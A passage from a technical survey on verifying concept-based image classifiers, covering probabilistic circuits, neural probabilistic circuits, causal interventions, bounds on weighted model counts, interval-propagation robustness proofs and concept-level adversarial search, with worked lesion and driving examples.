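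Computing a conditional probability takes a second pass through the circuit. To find how likely a referred lesion is to be uniform in colour, the engineer sets the weight of ¬C to 0 and leaves C at 0.6. The circuit then outputs 0.072, the probability that a lesion is both uniform in colour and referred. Dividing this by 0.304, the probability that a lesion is referred, gives the conditional probability, 0.237.

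This second pass relies on smoothness. To find the probability that a referred lesion has an irregular border, the engineer sets ¬B to 0. The circuit returns 0.232, so the probability is 0.232/0.304 = 0.763. Without the padding B ∨ ¬B, the circuit would have no ¬B input to set to 0, so it would still return 0.304. The result would be 0.304/0.304 = 1, falsely implying that every referred lesion has an irregular border.

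A single backward pass, like the one used to train neural networks, gives the derivative of the output with respect to every weight, so the engineer does not need an extra pass for each of the 112 concepts. Because the output is linear in each weight, multiplying a concept's weight by the corresponding derivative gives the probability that the concept is present and the model refers. For C, the derivative is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, and 0.6 × 0.12 is again 0.072.

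The weights can also describe a single image. For the lesion that the soft and hard models treat differently, the encoder outputs 0.4, 0.9 and 0.6. With these as weights, the circuit returns a referral probability of 0.592.

### Same marginals, different answers

The calculation above assumed that the three concepts are independent, which is unlikely for real lesions. Suppose instead that there are two equally common types of lesion, and that the concepts are independent within each type. In the first type, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3. In the second, they are 0, 0.1 and 0.9. The overall frequencies (the marginals) are still 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, but the answers differ.

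| | Independent concepts | Two types of lesion |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, not C | 0.048 | 0.147 |
| A, B, C | 0.072 | 0.063 |
| A, not B, not C | 0.072 | 0.063 |
| not A, B, not C | 0.112 | 0.103 |
| P(refer) | 0.304 | 0.376 |
| P(C given refer) | 0.237 | 0.168 |

The model refers the cases in the first four rows. Most of the difference comes from lesions with all three warning signs, which are three times as common when the signs tend to occur together. For a clinic that sees 1,000 lesions, the calculation that assumes the signs are independent gives 304 referrals, when there would be about 376.

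The error can be much larger. The marginals alone imply only that the referral rate lies between 5% and 55%. The rate is 5% if 5% of lesions have all three warning signs and the rest have exactly one, and it is 55% if 55% have exactly two and the rest have none. The accuracy of a referral rate computed by exact inference therefore depends on the accuracy of the distribution used.

### Learning the distribution

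A probabilistic circuit represents a joint distribution as a graph of weighted sums and products, and an algorithm can learn the circuit from data. In a small example with the two lesion types, a sum node at the top has two branches, each with a weight of 0.5. Each branch is a product of three simple distributions, one per concept.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, explain how such a circuit answers queries. It must be smooth and decomposable, with sums in place of OR gates and products in place of AND gates. To ignore a variable, the engineer sets all its inputs to 1. Ignoring B and C in the lesion example gives P(A) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3 in one pass. A conditional probability is a ratio of two passes. The probability that an asymmetric lesion is uniform in colour is

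(0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 × 0.9) / 0.3 = 0.09/0.3 = 0.3,

half the overall rate of 0.6. Each pass takes time linear in the size of the circuit.

These queries do not require determinism, because the branches of a weighted sum represent parts of a population, and the same combination of concepts can occur in more than one part without being counted twice. However, finding the most probable combination of values is generally hard without a condition similar to determinism. Chen and colleagues try all combinations, which is feasible for their small numbers of variables.

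To get the referral rate from a learned distribution, the engineer has to combine the distribution with the compiled predictor. With two lesion types, this means running the Boolean circuit once with each type's probabilities and averaging the results, 0.742 and 0.01, to get 0.376. A larger probabilistic circuit may contain far too many such parts to run the Boolean circuit separately for each. If both circuits split their variables according to the same vtree, software can multiply them in time proportional to the product of their sizes. No efficient general method exists for circuits with unrelated structures. An engineer who plans to ask such questions should therefore choose the vtree before learning the distribution.

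### Neural probabilistic circuits

Chen and colleagues use a probabilistic circuit as the task predictor itself. Their model, the neural probabilistic circuit (NPC), groups mutually exclusive concepts into attributes. For a traffic sign, "red" and "blue" are values of the attribute "colour". The encoder is a neural network that outputs a probability for each value of each attribute. The circuit represents the joint distribution of the attributes and the class.

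Training has three stages. In the first, the encoder learns to recognise the attributes from labelled images. The loss scales each attribute's error by its number of possible values, so attributes with many values do not dominate.

The second stage builds the circuit in one of two ways. The data-driven version uses LearnSPN, a top-down algorithm. It creates a product node where it finds mutually independent groups of variables. Otherwise, it clusters the examples and creates a sum node with one branch per cluster. It repeats this within each branch until only single variables remain. Given enough lesions of the two types above, it should find two clusters with independent concepts inside each. A second algorithm, CCCP, then adjusts the weights to make the training data as probable as possible.

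The other version builds the circuit from rules. A typical rule is that a sign is a circle, is red, has a slash and belongs to the class "no entry". Each rule becomes a product node, and one sum node combines them, weighting each by how often it holds in the training data. The circuit reproduces the observed frequencies exactly.

In the third stage, gradient descent adjusts the encoder and the circuit together to improve class predictions.

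For an image x, NPC computes the probability of class y as

P(y | x) = Σₐ P(y | a) × P(a₁ | x) × … × P(a_K | x),

where the sum runs over every combination a of values for the K attributes. The encoder supplies the probabilities of the attribute values, and the circuit supplies P(y | a) as a ratio of two passes. The formula relies on two assumptions. The attributes must contain everything in the image that is relevant to the class, and they must be independent of each other given the image. Chen and colleagues consider both mild, because a clear photograph of a sign shows its colour, shape and symbol. They also prove that the errors of the two parts limit the error of the whole model.

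The second assumption removes some of the benefit of learning a joint distribution. Suppose the encoder is unsure about a blurred lesion and outputs the attributes' base rates, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. If the circuit has learned the lesion rule perfectly, P(refer | a) is 1 for four combinations of attributes and 0 for the others, so NPC returns 0.304. If the photograph contains no information about the lesion, the correct answer is 0.376. Even if the circuit represents the two lesion types correctly, the formula uses only the probability of the class given the attributes, not how the attributes occur together. This error disappears when the encoder is certain about every attribute.

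Chen and colleagues tested NPC on four datasets: 35,000 pairs of handwritten digits, 39,209 German traffic signs (GTSRB), celebrity faces (CelebA) and animals (AwA2). They annotated the traffic signs with four attributes (colour, shape, symbol and text). For CelebA, they grouped eight concepts into five attributes and defined 127 classes from combinations of the concepts. For AwA2, they grouped 29 concepts into four attributes. The table shows the percentage of correct class predictions, averaged over five runs.

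| Model | MNIST addition | GTSRB | CelebA | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network without concepts | 99.1 | 99.9 | 37.0 | 93.4 |
| CBM with a linear layer | 98.6 | 99.8 | 16.6 | 82.3 |
| Concept embedding model | 98.7 | 99.7 | 25.2 | 85.1 |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | 94.6 | 87.1 | 7.1 | 44.1 |
| NPC, learned circuit | 99.2 | 99.9 | 33.7 | 87.3 |
| NPC, circuit built from rules | 99.2 | 99.9 | 31.7 | 68.5 |

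A concept embedding model represents each concept by a long vector, which carries more information than a probability but is hard to interpret. Nearly all the models are close to perfect on the digits and signs, so CelebA and AwA2 are more informative. On those two datasets, the learned circuit beats every other concept-based model and comes within about 3 points of the deep network on CelebA and 6 on AwA2.

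The linear layer scores 98.6% on the digits but scored zero in the experiment by Debot and colleagues, probably because the model chooses an answer differently in the two cases. A single linear threshold can't recognise "the sum is 1", but a linear model can add if it picks the class with the highest score. If the digits are i and j, the score s(i + j) − s²/2 for each possible sum s is linear in the concepts and highest at the correct sum.

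The rule-built circuit does worse on AwA2 because animals have many valid combinations of attribute values. A combination that never occurred in the training data has probability zero in this circuit. P(y | a) is then 0/0, which is undefined, and an engineer would have to decide what the model should do.

Much of the accuracy on AwA2 comes from the third stage, joint training. Without it, even with a well-trained encoder, the learned circuit reached 68.5% and the rule-built one 23.5%. But joint training optimizes for correct classes rather than correct frequencies, so the rule-built circuit's weights may no longer match the data afterwards. An engineer who needs trustworthy conditional probabilities should keep a copy of the circuit from the second stage, or compare the final circuit's probabilities with frequencies in held-out data.

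Chen and colleagues also use marginals to handle unavailable attributes. The circuit can sum over the missing attribute's values, and the rest of the model works as before. For traffic signs, removing colour or shape lowered accuracy only slightly, but removing the symbol or text lowered it a lot. A stop sign is still recognisable without its colour, while speed-limit signs differ only in their text.

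### When the combined query is expensive

A single conditional query on the circuit is fast, but a prediction needs one for every combination of attribute values. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2025) gives the amount of computation as the size of the encoder plus |S| × |A₁| × … × |A_K|, where |S| is the number of edges in the circuit and |A_k| is the number of values of attribute k. Two digits have 100 combinations and five digits have 100,000, and for the 112 bird attributes the sum would have far too many terms to compute. The paper's robust variant of NPC reduces the computation by querying only combinations common in the training data.

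The measured times grew more slowly than this formula suggests. Inference took 6.78 seconds with three digits per image and 16.52 seconds with five, although the number of combinations rose a hundredfold. This is probably because a graphics processor handles many combinations at once, which helps only while their number is moderate. Since P(y | a) does not depend on the image, a program could also compute it once for every combination and store the results, but the table would need one entry per combination.

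The difficulty is that P(y | a) is the ratio of two circuit outputs, and a ratio of circuits is generally not a tractable circuit, so the program can't move the sum over a inside the ratio. A compiled Boolean predictor avoids this problem because its P(y | a) is always 0 or 1. The same sum is then a WMC, which takes one pass regardless of the number of concepts. For a model with a hundred concepts, a compiled predictor would therefore need much less computation than an NPC to handle soft concepts, provided its circuit is small.

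Learned circuits also support fewer proofs. If P(y, c) is exactly zero, one pass proves that the circuit gives class y no probability in any possible combination that contains concept c. A small positive value does not rule out a combination in which y is likely. With two lesion types, for example, the model refers 10.5% of lesions of uniform colour, but that figure averages over one combination that it always refers and three that it never does. For an NPC, P(y | c) could likewise be low even though y is the most probable class for some rare combination, so a low value cannot replace the consistency check on a Boolean circuit.

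### Conditioning and intervening

Users of a CBM can correct a concept that the encoder has predicted wrongly, and the task predictor then recomputes the class. In most CBMs, the other concepts keep their old values. *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2026) presents a model, the CNPC, that updates them too. Its circuit is compiled from a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second.

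Such a circuit can answer both conditional and interventional questions, which are easy to confuse. Conditioning on A = 1 means considering only lesions that are asymmetric, while intervening to set A = 1 means making a lesion asymmetric, whatever it was before. Suppose the lesion's type causes all three concepts. Only the first type is ever asymmetric, so if a lesion is asymmetric, the probability of uniform colour is 0.3. But if a surgeon's cut makes a random lesion asymmetric, its type doesn't change, so the probability of uniform colour stays at 0.6.

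In this example, the causal graph has arrows from the type to A, B and C. A compiler starts with an expression that multiplies the relevant probabilities for each combination of values and adds up the products. It then moves each sum as far inwards as possible, a procedure called variable elimination. This gives the same circuit as before, with a weighted sum over the two types and a product of three factors for each. Finding the best order of elimination is NP-hard, so Chen and Zhao use a heuristic. As with Boolean circuits, queries are fast once the circuit exists, but the circuit can be exponentially large.

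The circuit has separate inputs for the causal probabilities and the observed values. To condition on A = 1, the engineer sets the input for A = 0 to 0 and divides the results of two passes, as before, which gives 0.09/0.3 = 0.3. To intervene, the engineer also replaces the probabilities of A given the type with 1, which removes the influence of the type on A. The pass for uniform colour then gives 0.5 × 1 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.6, with no division.

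Chen and Zhao assume that the graph includes every common cause. A graph with only A, B and C would violate this assumption because it leaves out the lesion's type. If an engineer drew an arrow from A to C to explain why they are related, the circuit would predict 0.3 for the surgeon's lesion instead of 0.6.

### Updating other concepts after a correction

CNPC treats a user's correction as an intervention. Ideally, the update would combine the intervention with the evidence in the image, but computing this exactly requires a model of how the image depends on the concepts, which is generally unavailable. CNPC therefore mixes two distributions over the attributes: the encoder's output with the corrected value filled in, which doesn't account for the causal links, and the circuit's distribution after the intervention, which leaves out the image. CNPC raises the encoder's probabilities to the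 power 1 − α and the circuit's to the power α, multiplies them and rescales the results to sum to 1. When α = 0, CNPC is an ordinary NPC.

In Chen and Zhao's version of MNIST addition, the second digit is one more than the first in 80% of cases (with 0 after 9), and each of the other nine digits follows in about 2.2%. Suppose a user corrects the first digit to 5, and the encoder gives the second digit a 0.7 probability of being a 9 and 0.3 of being a 6. The probability of a 6 rises to 0.62 with α = 0.3 and to 0.96 with α = 0.9. With either value, the predicted sum changes from 14 to 11. If the second digit really is a 9, the update introduces an error.

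Chen and Zhao compared CNPC with five other models, including an ordinary CBM, NPC and another model that uses a causal graph. They tested the models on digits, faces and two datasets sampled from known networks, one for medical diagnosis and one for cell signalling. When the test data resembled the training data, CNPC was the most accurate on the digits for every number of corrections, but all the models performed about equally well on the other datasets.

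The differences were much larger when the images changed. Rotating them by 180 degrees reduced the encoder's accuracy on single attributes from over 92% to below 20% on the digits, and from over 85% to about 50% on the faces. CNPC beat the next best model by 23% after one correction on the digits and by 24% after two corrections on the faces. CNPC also did best after corrections when Chen and Zhao added adversarial noise or reversed the colours paired with each digit in training.

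These tests favour CNPC because the changes affect the images but not the relationships between the concepts. On the rotated digits, a program that ignored the second image and always added one to the corrected first digit would be right 80% of the time. Accuracy on rotated images also rose steadily as α increased and the encoder had less weight. Chen and Zhao did not test what happens when the relationships between concepts also change.

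A correction may also not be an intervention at all. A clinician who corrects "symmetric" to "asymmetric" has learned something about the lesion but has not altered it. Conditioning seems the better choice, because it also updates beliefs about the causes of the corrected concept. The experiments cannot show which is better, because Chen and Zhao corrected attributes from the top of the causal graph down. If every cause of a corrected attribute has already been corrected, and the graph omits no common causes, conditioning and intervening give the same distribution over the remaining attributes. The two would differ if a user corrected an effect before its cause, which could easily happen in a clinic.

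### Lower and upper bounds

Compiling a formula for exact WMC is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. If compilation takes too long, the engineer can stop early and use bounds. Dierckx and colleagues build two circuits from the unfinished search. One adds up the probabilities of the satisfying assignments found so far, which gives a lower bound. The other subtracts the probabilities of the non-satisfying assignments found so far from 1, which gives an upper bound.

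The paper's example is the formula (¬x₁ ∨ x₃) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃), where the three variables are true with probabilities 0.99, 0.5 and 0.65. Suppose the search stops before it reaches the case where x₁ and x₂ are both false. When x₁ is true, the formula holds only if x₃ is also true, which has probability 0.99 × 0.65 = 0.6435. When x₁ is false and x₂ is true, the formula always holds, which adds 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The lower bound on the formula's probability is therefore 0.6485. The search has also found that the formula fails when x₁ is true and x₃ is false, which has probability 0.3465, so the upper bound is 1 − 0.3465 = 0.6535. The exact value is 0.65175, and the gap of 0.005 between the bounds is the probability of the unexplored case.

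Bounds are enough to verify some requirements. For example, if the upper bound on the probability of a violation is 0.8%, a requirement that it stay below 1% is met. Conditional probabilities are more sensitive to the gap between the bounds, especially when the condition is rare. If the bounds are 0.07 and 0.08 for "referred and uniform in colour", and 0.23 and 0.24 for "referred and not uniform in colour", the probability that a referred lesion is uniform in colour lies between 0.07/0.31 and 0.08/0.31, or about 0.23 and 0.26. If referrals were ten times rarer and the gaps stayed at 0.01, with bounds of 0.007 and 0.017 for the first event and 0.023 and 0.033 for the second, the range would be from about 0.18 to 0.43.

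The bounds remain valid when the weights change, but they can become much looser. If the probability of x₁ in the example falls from 0.99 to 0.1, the unexplored case has a probability of 0.45, and the bounds are 0.515 and 0.965. Schlandals, the solver that Dierckx and colleagues use, searches the most probable assignments first, so its circuits are best suited to the weights it started with. In a concept-based classifier, the weights change with every image, so an engineer would need to monitor the gap between the bounds and continue compiling when it grows too wide.

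Dierckx and colleagues developed the method for training, where a single bound can be misleading even when it is tight. In the example, the exact probability decreases as the probability of x₁ increases, with a slope of −0.175. The lower bound has a slope of +0.15, so training on it alone would push the parameter in the wrong direction. The upper bound has a slope of −0.35, and the two slopes average −0.1, which has the correct sign.

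They tested the method by learning the parameters of three Bayesian networks. Training on exact circuits could use only the queries that compiled within ten minutes. On one network, 50 seconds of partial compilation per query gave an average test error of 0.003 with both bounds, compared with 0.020 for the lower bound alone and 0.044 for exact circuits. On another, the error was 0.036 with the lower bound alone and 0.066 with both bounds. Building the circuits added little time for most queries.

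AIhub's *Learning from logical constraints with lower- and upper-bound arithmetic circuits* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, notes that the bounds can be loose and that tight ones may still take a long time to compute for complex formulas. It lists tests in complete systems with neural networks as future work, so it is not yet clear how tight the bounds would be for a concept-based classifier.

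## Carrying a guarantee from concepts to images

So far, every probability that entered a circuit was a fixed number. In practice, the encoder computes these numbers from a photograph, and a slightly different photograph gives slightly different numbers. Proving something about all photographs close to a given one requires knowing how much the encoder's outputs can change and how much this changes the circuit's output. Manginas and colleagues determine both in one computation. They count two images as close if no pixel differs by more than ε, even if every pixel differs.

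### Ranges instead of numbers

The method, interval bound propagation, replaces each number in the network with a range. Suppose a unit computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ from two pixels, where x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.2. Its lowest value is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and its highest is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. The usual activation functions never decrease, so the program can apply them to both ends of the range. Repeating this layer by layer produces a range for each concept probability.

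These ranges always contain the true values, but they are often too wide. If a second unit also computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ and a third subtracts one of these units from the other, the result is always 0. Interval propagation ignores that the two units are always equal and returns a range from −0.7 to 0.7. Such errors build up over the layers. A passed check is still a proof for every image within ε, but a failed check may only mean that the bounds were loose.

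An arithmetic circuit contains only additions, subtractions and multiplications, so a verifier can treat it as a few more layers of the network. Manginas and colleagues attach the circuit to the encoder's outputs and export the whole system in ONNX, a standard file format for neural networks. They then run an existing verifier, auto_LiRPA, on it. Their circuits represent rules people wrote in advance, but a compiled task predictor would attach to the encoder in the same way.

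### The braking rule

Their driving example has two rules. The vehicle must brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and it must accelerate exactly when it does not brake. If b, r and c are the probabilities of braking, a red light and a car in front, both rules hold with probability

p = b + (1 − b)(1 − r)(1 − c).

Braking satisfies the rules whatever is on the road, while accelerating satisfies them only if there is neither a red light nor a car.

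Suppose that, for all images within ε of a photograph, b stays between 0.6 and 0.8, r between 0.5 and 0.7, and c between 0.7 and 0.9. Raising b raises p, while raising r or c lowers it. The lowest value of p is therefore 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.612, and the highest is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.830. The photograph passes because p stays above 0.5.

The circuit in the paper has a separate input for "accelerate", which here ranges from 0.2 to 0.4. A verifier that treats this input as unrelated to b will combine a braking probability of 0.6 with an accelerating probability of 0.2, although the two must add up to 1. The range for p widens to between 0.606 and 0.860. Replacing the extra input with 1 − b does not help, since interval propagation still handles the two occurrences of b separately. But the formula can also be written as

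p = 1 − (1 − b)[1 − (1 − r)(1 − c)],

which is 1 minus the probability of accelerating when there is a reason to brake. Each variable now occurs only once, and interval propagation returns the exact range, 0.612 to 0.830.

"Accelerate" and "brake" are the two outputs of a softmax, which turns a network's scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Treating them as independent concepts would give the wrong weighted model count even before any image is perturbed. In an example from Manginas and colleagues, the probabilities are 0.7 for braking, 0.3 for accelerating, 0.6 for a red light and 0.8 for a car, so the correct result is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724. With independent weights, "brake and do not accelerate" would contribute 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and "accelerate and do not brake, with a clear road" would contribute 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.0072. The total, 0.497, is below the threshold because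 42% of the probability goes to the impossible cases in which the vehicle does both or neither.

### Why exact bounds are hard

The circuit's output is linear in each input when the others are fixed, so its highest and lowest values occur at corners, where every input is at one end of its range. With n inputs there are 2^n corners. The braking rule in b, r and c has only 8, but 112 bird attributes give far too many to check.

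Without a compiled circuit, each corner would also require a weighted model count, which is #P-hard. Manginas and colleagues describe the combined problem as NP^#P-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as any problem an NP search could solve if it could count a formula's solutions in a single step. The published version of the paper, *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (Manginas, Manginas et al., 2025), instead proves that a yes-or-no version of the core computation is NP^PP-complete. Compilation reduces the work for each corner to one pass through the circuit, but finding the right corner is still NP-hard.

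The search is unnecessary if the task predictor is unate, like the lesion rule. Each concept can then push the referral probability in only one direction, provided the concepts are independent given the image, so two passes through the circuit give the exact range. Suppose the encoder's ranges are 0.7 to 0.9 for asymmetry (A), 0.6 to 0.8 for an irregular border (B) and 0.4 to 0.6 for uniform colour (C). The referral probability is lowest, at 0.604, when A and B are at their minimum and C is at its maximum. It is highest, at 0.876, when A and B are at their maximum and C is at its minimum. The decision to refer therefore holds for every nearby image. Interval propagation through the lesion circuit can't prove this, because it gives a range of 0.472 to 1.116 even without the padding for smoothness, which would widen the range further. An engineer who has already checked the direction of each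 concept's effect should therefore use the two passes instead.

Hard concepts allow a simpler check, although Manginas and colleagues do not try it. If the range for a concept lies entirely above or entirely below one half, its rounded value is the same for every image within ε. In the lesion example, A and B always round to 1, while C may round to either value. Since A ∧ B is a sufficient reason for referral, the model refers the lesion whichever value C takes. The engineer needs only the ranges from the encoder and one "always refer" check on the Boolean circuit.

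### Certified digits and driving scenes

Manginas and colleagues tested how well intervals work as the circuit grows. A network with 98% accuracy reads single handwritten digits, and a circuit computes the probability of each possible sum. The table compares using intervals throughout the system with a hybrid method, which uses intervals for the network and the optimisation program Gurobi to find exact bounds for the circuit. All results are for ε = 0.001, and the probability ranges are averages over the test set.

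| Digits added | Certified, hybrid | Certified, intervals | Probability of correct sum, hybrid | Probability of correct sum, intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60% | 90.60% | 0.871–0.981 | 0.871–0.982 |
| 3 | 86.17% | 86.11% | 0.815–0.972 | 0.815–0.974 |
| 4 | 81.33% | 81.21% | 0.764–0.962 | 0.763–0.965 |
| 5 | 78.31% | 76.67% | 0.731–0.928 | 0.716–0.958 |

Using intervals in the circuit lowers the certified share by less than two percentage points, even with five digits. The decline from row to row can be explained by the growing number of digits that must be certified at once. If 95.2% of single digits can be certified, the chance of certifying every digit is 90.6% for two digits, 86.3% for three, 82.1% for four and 78.2% for five. These figures are almost the same as the hybrid results.

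The hybrid method was far slower than interval propagation, which completed every setting on one thread. At ε = 0.01 with five digits, the hybrid method finished no cases in 72 hours, although Gurobi could use up to 1,024 threads. Marabou, an exact verifier for neural networks, needed an average of 314 seconds per image to check the digit network alone.

The driving experiment used 3,143 frames from 22 dashcam videos. In each, the vehicle was either moving on a clear road or stopped at a red light or behind a stopped car, so the labels always satisfied the two rules. One six-layer network detected red lights and cars with 97.2% accuracy, and another chose the action with 96.3% accuracy. The table shows the share of test images for which the lower bound on p was above one half.

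| ε | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 96.82% | 92.68% | 82.64% | 6.21% | 0.00% |

Each image took about 0.09 seconds, whatever the value of ε. The hybrid method gave nearly identical results, because the circuit is tiny and the loose bounds come from the networks. The 0% in the last column means only that the verifier could not rule out, for any image, that changing pixels by 0.001 would make the vehicle break the rules. Such a change may not exist. Manginas and colleagues suggest tighter propagation methods and certified training, which trains a network to be easier to verify.

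A threshold of one half is also lenient. Since p is never smaller than b, any image passes if braking is certain to be the more likely action, whatever the other network detects. When the vehicle accelerates, an image can pass with a 49% chance of breaking the rules. The verifier already computes a lower bound on p, so an engineer could raise the threshold to 0.99 without extra computation, although fewer images would pass.

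### What small perturbations cover

The certified changes are extremely small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the camera stores 256 levels of brightness, neighbouring levels are about 0.0039 apart. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one level, so none of the certified neighbourhoods in the driving experiment contains a second image that the camera could have stored. The proofs show that the method works on realistic image sizes, but they would be of almost no practical use to a vehicle in traffic.

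A larger ε would help against sensor noise and some deliberate attacks, but it would still poorly describe the changes that matter most on the road. Dimming a whole image by 5% can change pixels by up to 0.05, and moving the camera slightly can turn a white pixel at the edge of a sign black. The changed images look the same to a person, but a bound on individual pixels would have to be huge to include them, and it would also include images with a different meaning.

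In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) also object that small pixel changes have no meaning in terms of concepts. They use an image generator with its own concept layer and change its internal state in two ways. A geometric change adds noise to the vector that the generator turns into an image, and a semantic change switches some of the generator's concepts on or off. They then compare a standard classifier with a concept-based one built on the same type of network.

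On 200 bird species with 15 concepts, the concept-based model changed its prediction more often than the standard one at every strength of both kinds of change. Only the difference for five switched concepts remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On RIVAL-10, a dataset of ten classes of animals and vehicles with 18 attributes, both models almost never changed their predictions. These results suggest that a bottleneck alone does not make a classifier robust.

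Zhang and colleagues also compute certificates with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy versions of an input and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the two most common classes receive shares p_A and p_B of the votes. The majority answer then stays the same for any change to the generator's input vector no longer than

R = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

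where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and shares of 90% and 10%, R is about 0.128. A similar certificate gives the number of concepts that can be switched without changing the answer.

Unlike the proofs from interval propagation, these certificates hold only with a chosen level of confidence, because the vote shares are estimated from samples. They apply to the majority vote, not to the original classifier, and cover only images that the generator can produce. For semantic changes, a stable answer isn't always right, since a bird with a different bill and wings may belong to another species.

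### Reading concepts from an ordinary network

Many image classifiers have no concept bottleneck, so there is no task predictor over concepts to compile, and nothing in the network is labelled "metallic" or "wheels". *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as vectors and places matching pairs close together. The paper's specification language, Con_spec, compares the strength of two concepts in an image. For example, a developer can require that "metallic" is stronger than "ears" whenever the network predicts "truck".

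A concept's vector is the average of CLIP's vectors for many captions that mention the concept, such as "a photo of a metallic object". A fitted affine map (a linear map plus a constant) takes the classifier's embedding of an image, the 512 numbers that its last layer uses, to CLIP's space of image vectors. The concept's strength in the image is the cosine of the angle between this mapped embedding and the concept's vector.

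The check looks for an embedding that the last layer classifies as "truck" but for which "ears" is at least as strong as "metallic". Although cosines are not linear, comparing these two gives a linear inequality because the length of the image vector appears in both and cancels out. The last layer is also linear, so every condition is a linear inequality, and a solver needs at most a few seconds per specification. When a specification fails, the solver can also report how badly it can be violated.

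Mangal and colleagues prove that checking the last layer on all embeddings of a set of images is equivalent to checking the whole network on those images. But nobody knows how to mathematically define the set of all realistic truck photographs, so the researchers use a box around the embeddings of the trucks in their dataset, spanning the lowest to the highest value of each of the 512 numbers. Most combinations of values in this box probably never come from a photograph, and the embedding of a new truck photograph can fall outside it.

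They applied this to a ResNet18 network with 96.7% accuracy on RIVAL-10. For each class, they counted attributes present in more than 70% of training images as relevant and paired each with every irrelevant one. "Truck" has 6 relevant attributes and 12 irrelevant ones, which gives 72 of the 522 comparisons. They tried to verify only the comparisons that held for over 95% of the training images.

Most of the proofs failed. Boxes around correctly classified images had smaller violations than boxes around everything the network labelled "truck", and dividing the class into 11 smaller boxes reduced the violations further. All specifications held in two of these boxes and in one of the ten for "car", but each of these three contained a single input. When Mangal and colleagues used CLIP itself as the classifier, the solver found counterexamples in every region they tried, even within a quarter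 of a standard deviation of the average embedding. Some of these counterexamples may be real faults, but the researchers often attributed violations to noise, meaning that the boxes included embeddings unlike those of real images.

Even a successful proof would depend on how CLIP represents the concepts, which the researchers could only test empirically. On test images of trucks and cars, the expected comparisons held at consistently high rates, except those involving "text". The affine map explained about 79% of the variance in CLIP's vectors. When the network misclassified one plane as a ship, CLIP classified the original image correctly but classified the mapped embedding as a ship. The mapped concepts therefore seem to describe what the network has encoded, including its mistakes, and not necessarily what is in the picture.

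### Searching for violations

If a proof is infeasible, an engineer can still look for counterexamples. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose doing this for rules such as "if a sign is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign". They leave the trained network unchanged and add a small linear classifier for each concept to its hidden layers. Mangal and colleagues use a single layer, but here different concepts can use different layers, which is useful because simple visual properties such as colour may be easier to detect early in the network.

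An ordinary adversarial attack makes a tiny change to an image so that the network no longer recognises the stop sign. The proposed attack must also keep "red" and "octagonal" active, because the network violates the rule only if it detects both concepts but not a stop sign. The proposed attack can find errors that an ordinary attack would miss. For the rule "if a sign is not octagonal, it is not a stop sign", a successful attack may leave the class unchanged and only make the network stop detecting the octagon.

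Standard attack algorithms follow gradients, so the rule needs a numerical value with a usable gradient, which fuzzy logic provides. In one version, the value of an AND is the product of its inputs and the value of "not a" is 1 − a. If the network gives 0.9 for "red", 0.8 for "octagonal" and 0.7 for "stop sign", the rule has the value 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.784. The algorithm changes the pixels step by step to lower this value.

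Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that ordinary attacks are the special case of theirs in which the concepts have no conditions, and that adding concept conditions never enlarges the set of outputs that count as a successful attack. They expect this to make the search more efficient, but a smaller set may also be harder to reach. Their remaining theorem concerns networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with 0. Each concept classifier divides its layer into two halves, and a backward pass through the network combines these into a region that must contain the hidden values of every counterexample. If the region is empty, the rule is proven. But each ReLU layer can split the region into more pieces, so even a single pass may take a lot of computation in a large network.

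The paper reports no experiments, so how often the search succeeds is unknown. Dankworth and Schwalbe plan to test the attack on handwritten digits, traffic signs and ImageNet photographs, and to find out whether retraining on the counterexamples makes networks more robust. A failed search would not prove that there are no violations, because the algorithm might have missed one. If the search succeeds, an engineer can examine the specific image it produces, although the fault may lie in an added concept classifier rather than the original network.

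In a concept bottleneck model with hard concepts, a circuit check can settle the same question for every image at once, so an attacker can change the prediction only by making the encoder report different concepts. (Chen and Zhao study attacks of this kind on neural probabilistic circuits.)

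## How misread concepts weaken a verified property

An encoder can misread concepts even when nobody attacks it, and class accuracy is a poor guide to how often this happens. *ReCAP* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2026) studied models that diagnose medical images by reading concepts one at a time until they are confident. Across five datasets, 27.1% of the correct diagnoses from the strongest earlier method relied on at least one misread concept. The paper's own method reduced this share to 9.6%. For one photograph of a melanoma, three earlier methods gave the right diagnosis after reading four or five concepts each, of which one or two were wrong.

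A circuit proof covers only the reported values, so what it implies about the lesion itself depends on how often the encoder is wrong. The calculations below assume that every concept has a fixed intended meaning and that the encoder sometimes reports the wrong value. (An encoder that has learned a different meaning altogether is a separate problem.)

### From reported concepts to true ones

Dankworth and Schwalbe note that a rule from concepts to a class can fail because the network detects a concept that isn't there or misses a class it should have predicted. With a verified task predictor, the class always follows the rule for the reported concepts, so the rule can fail only when the network misreads a concept. A simple bound follows in a few steps, though it does not come from a published paper.

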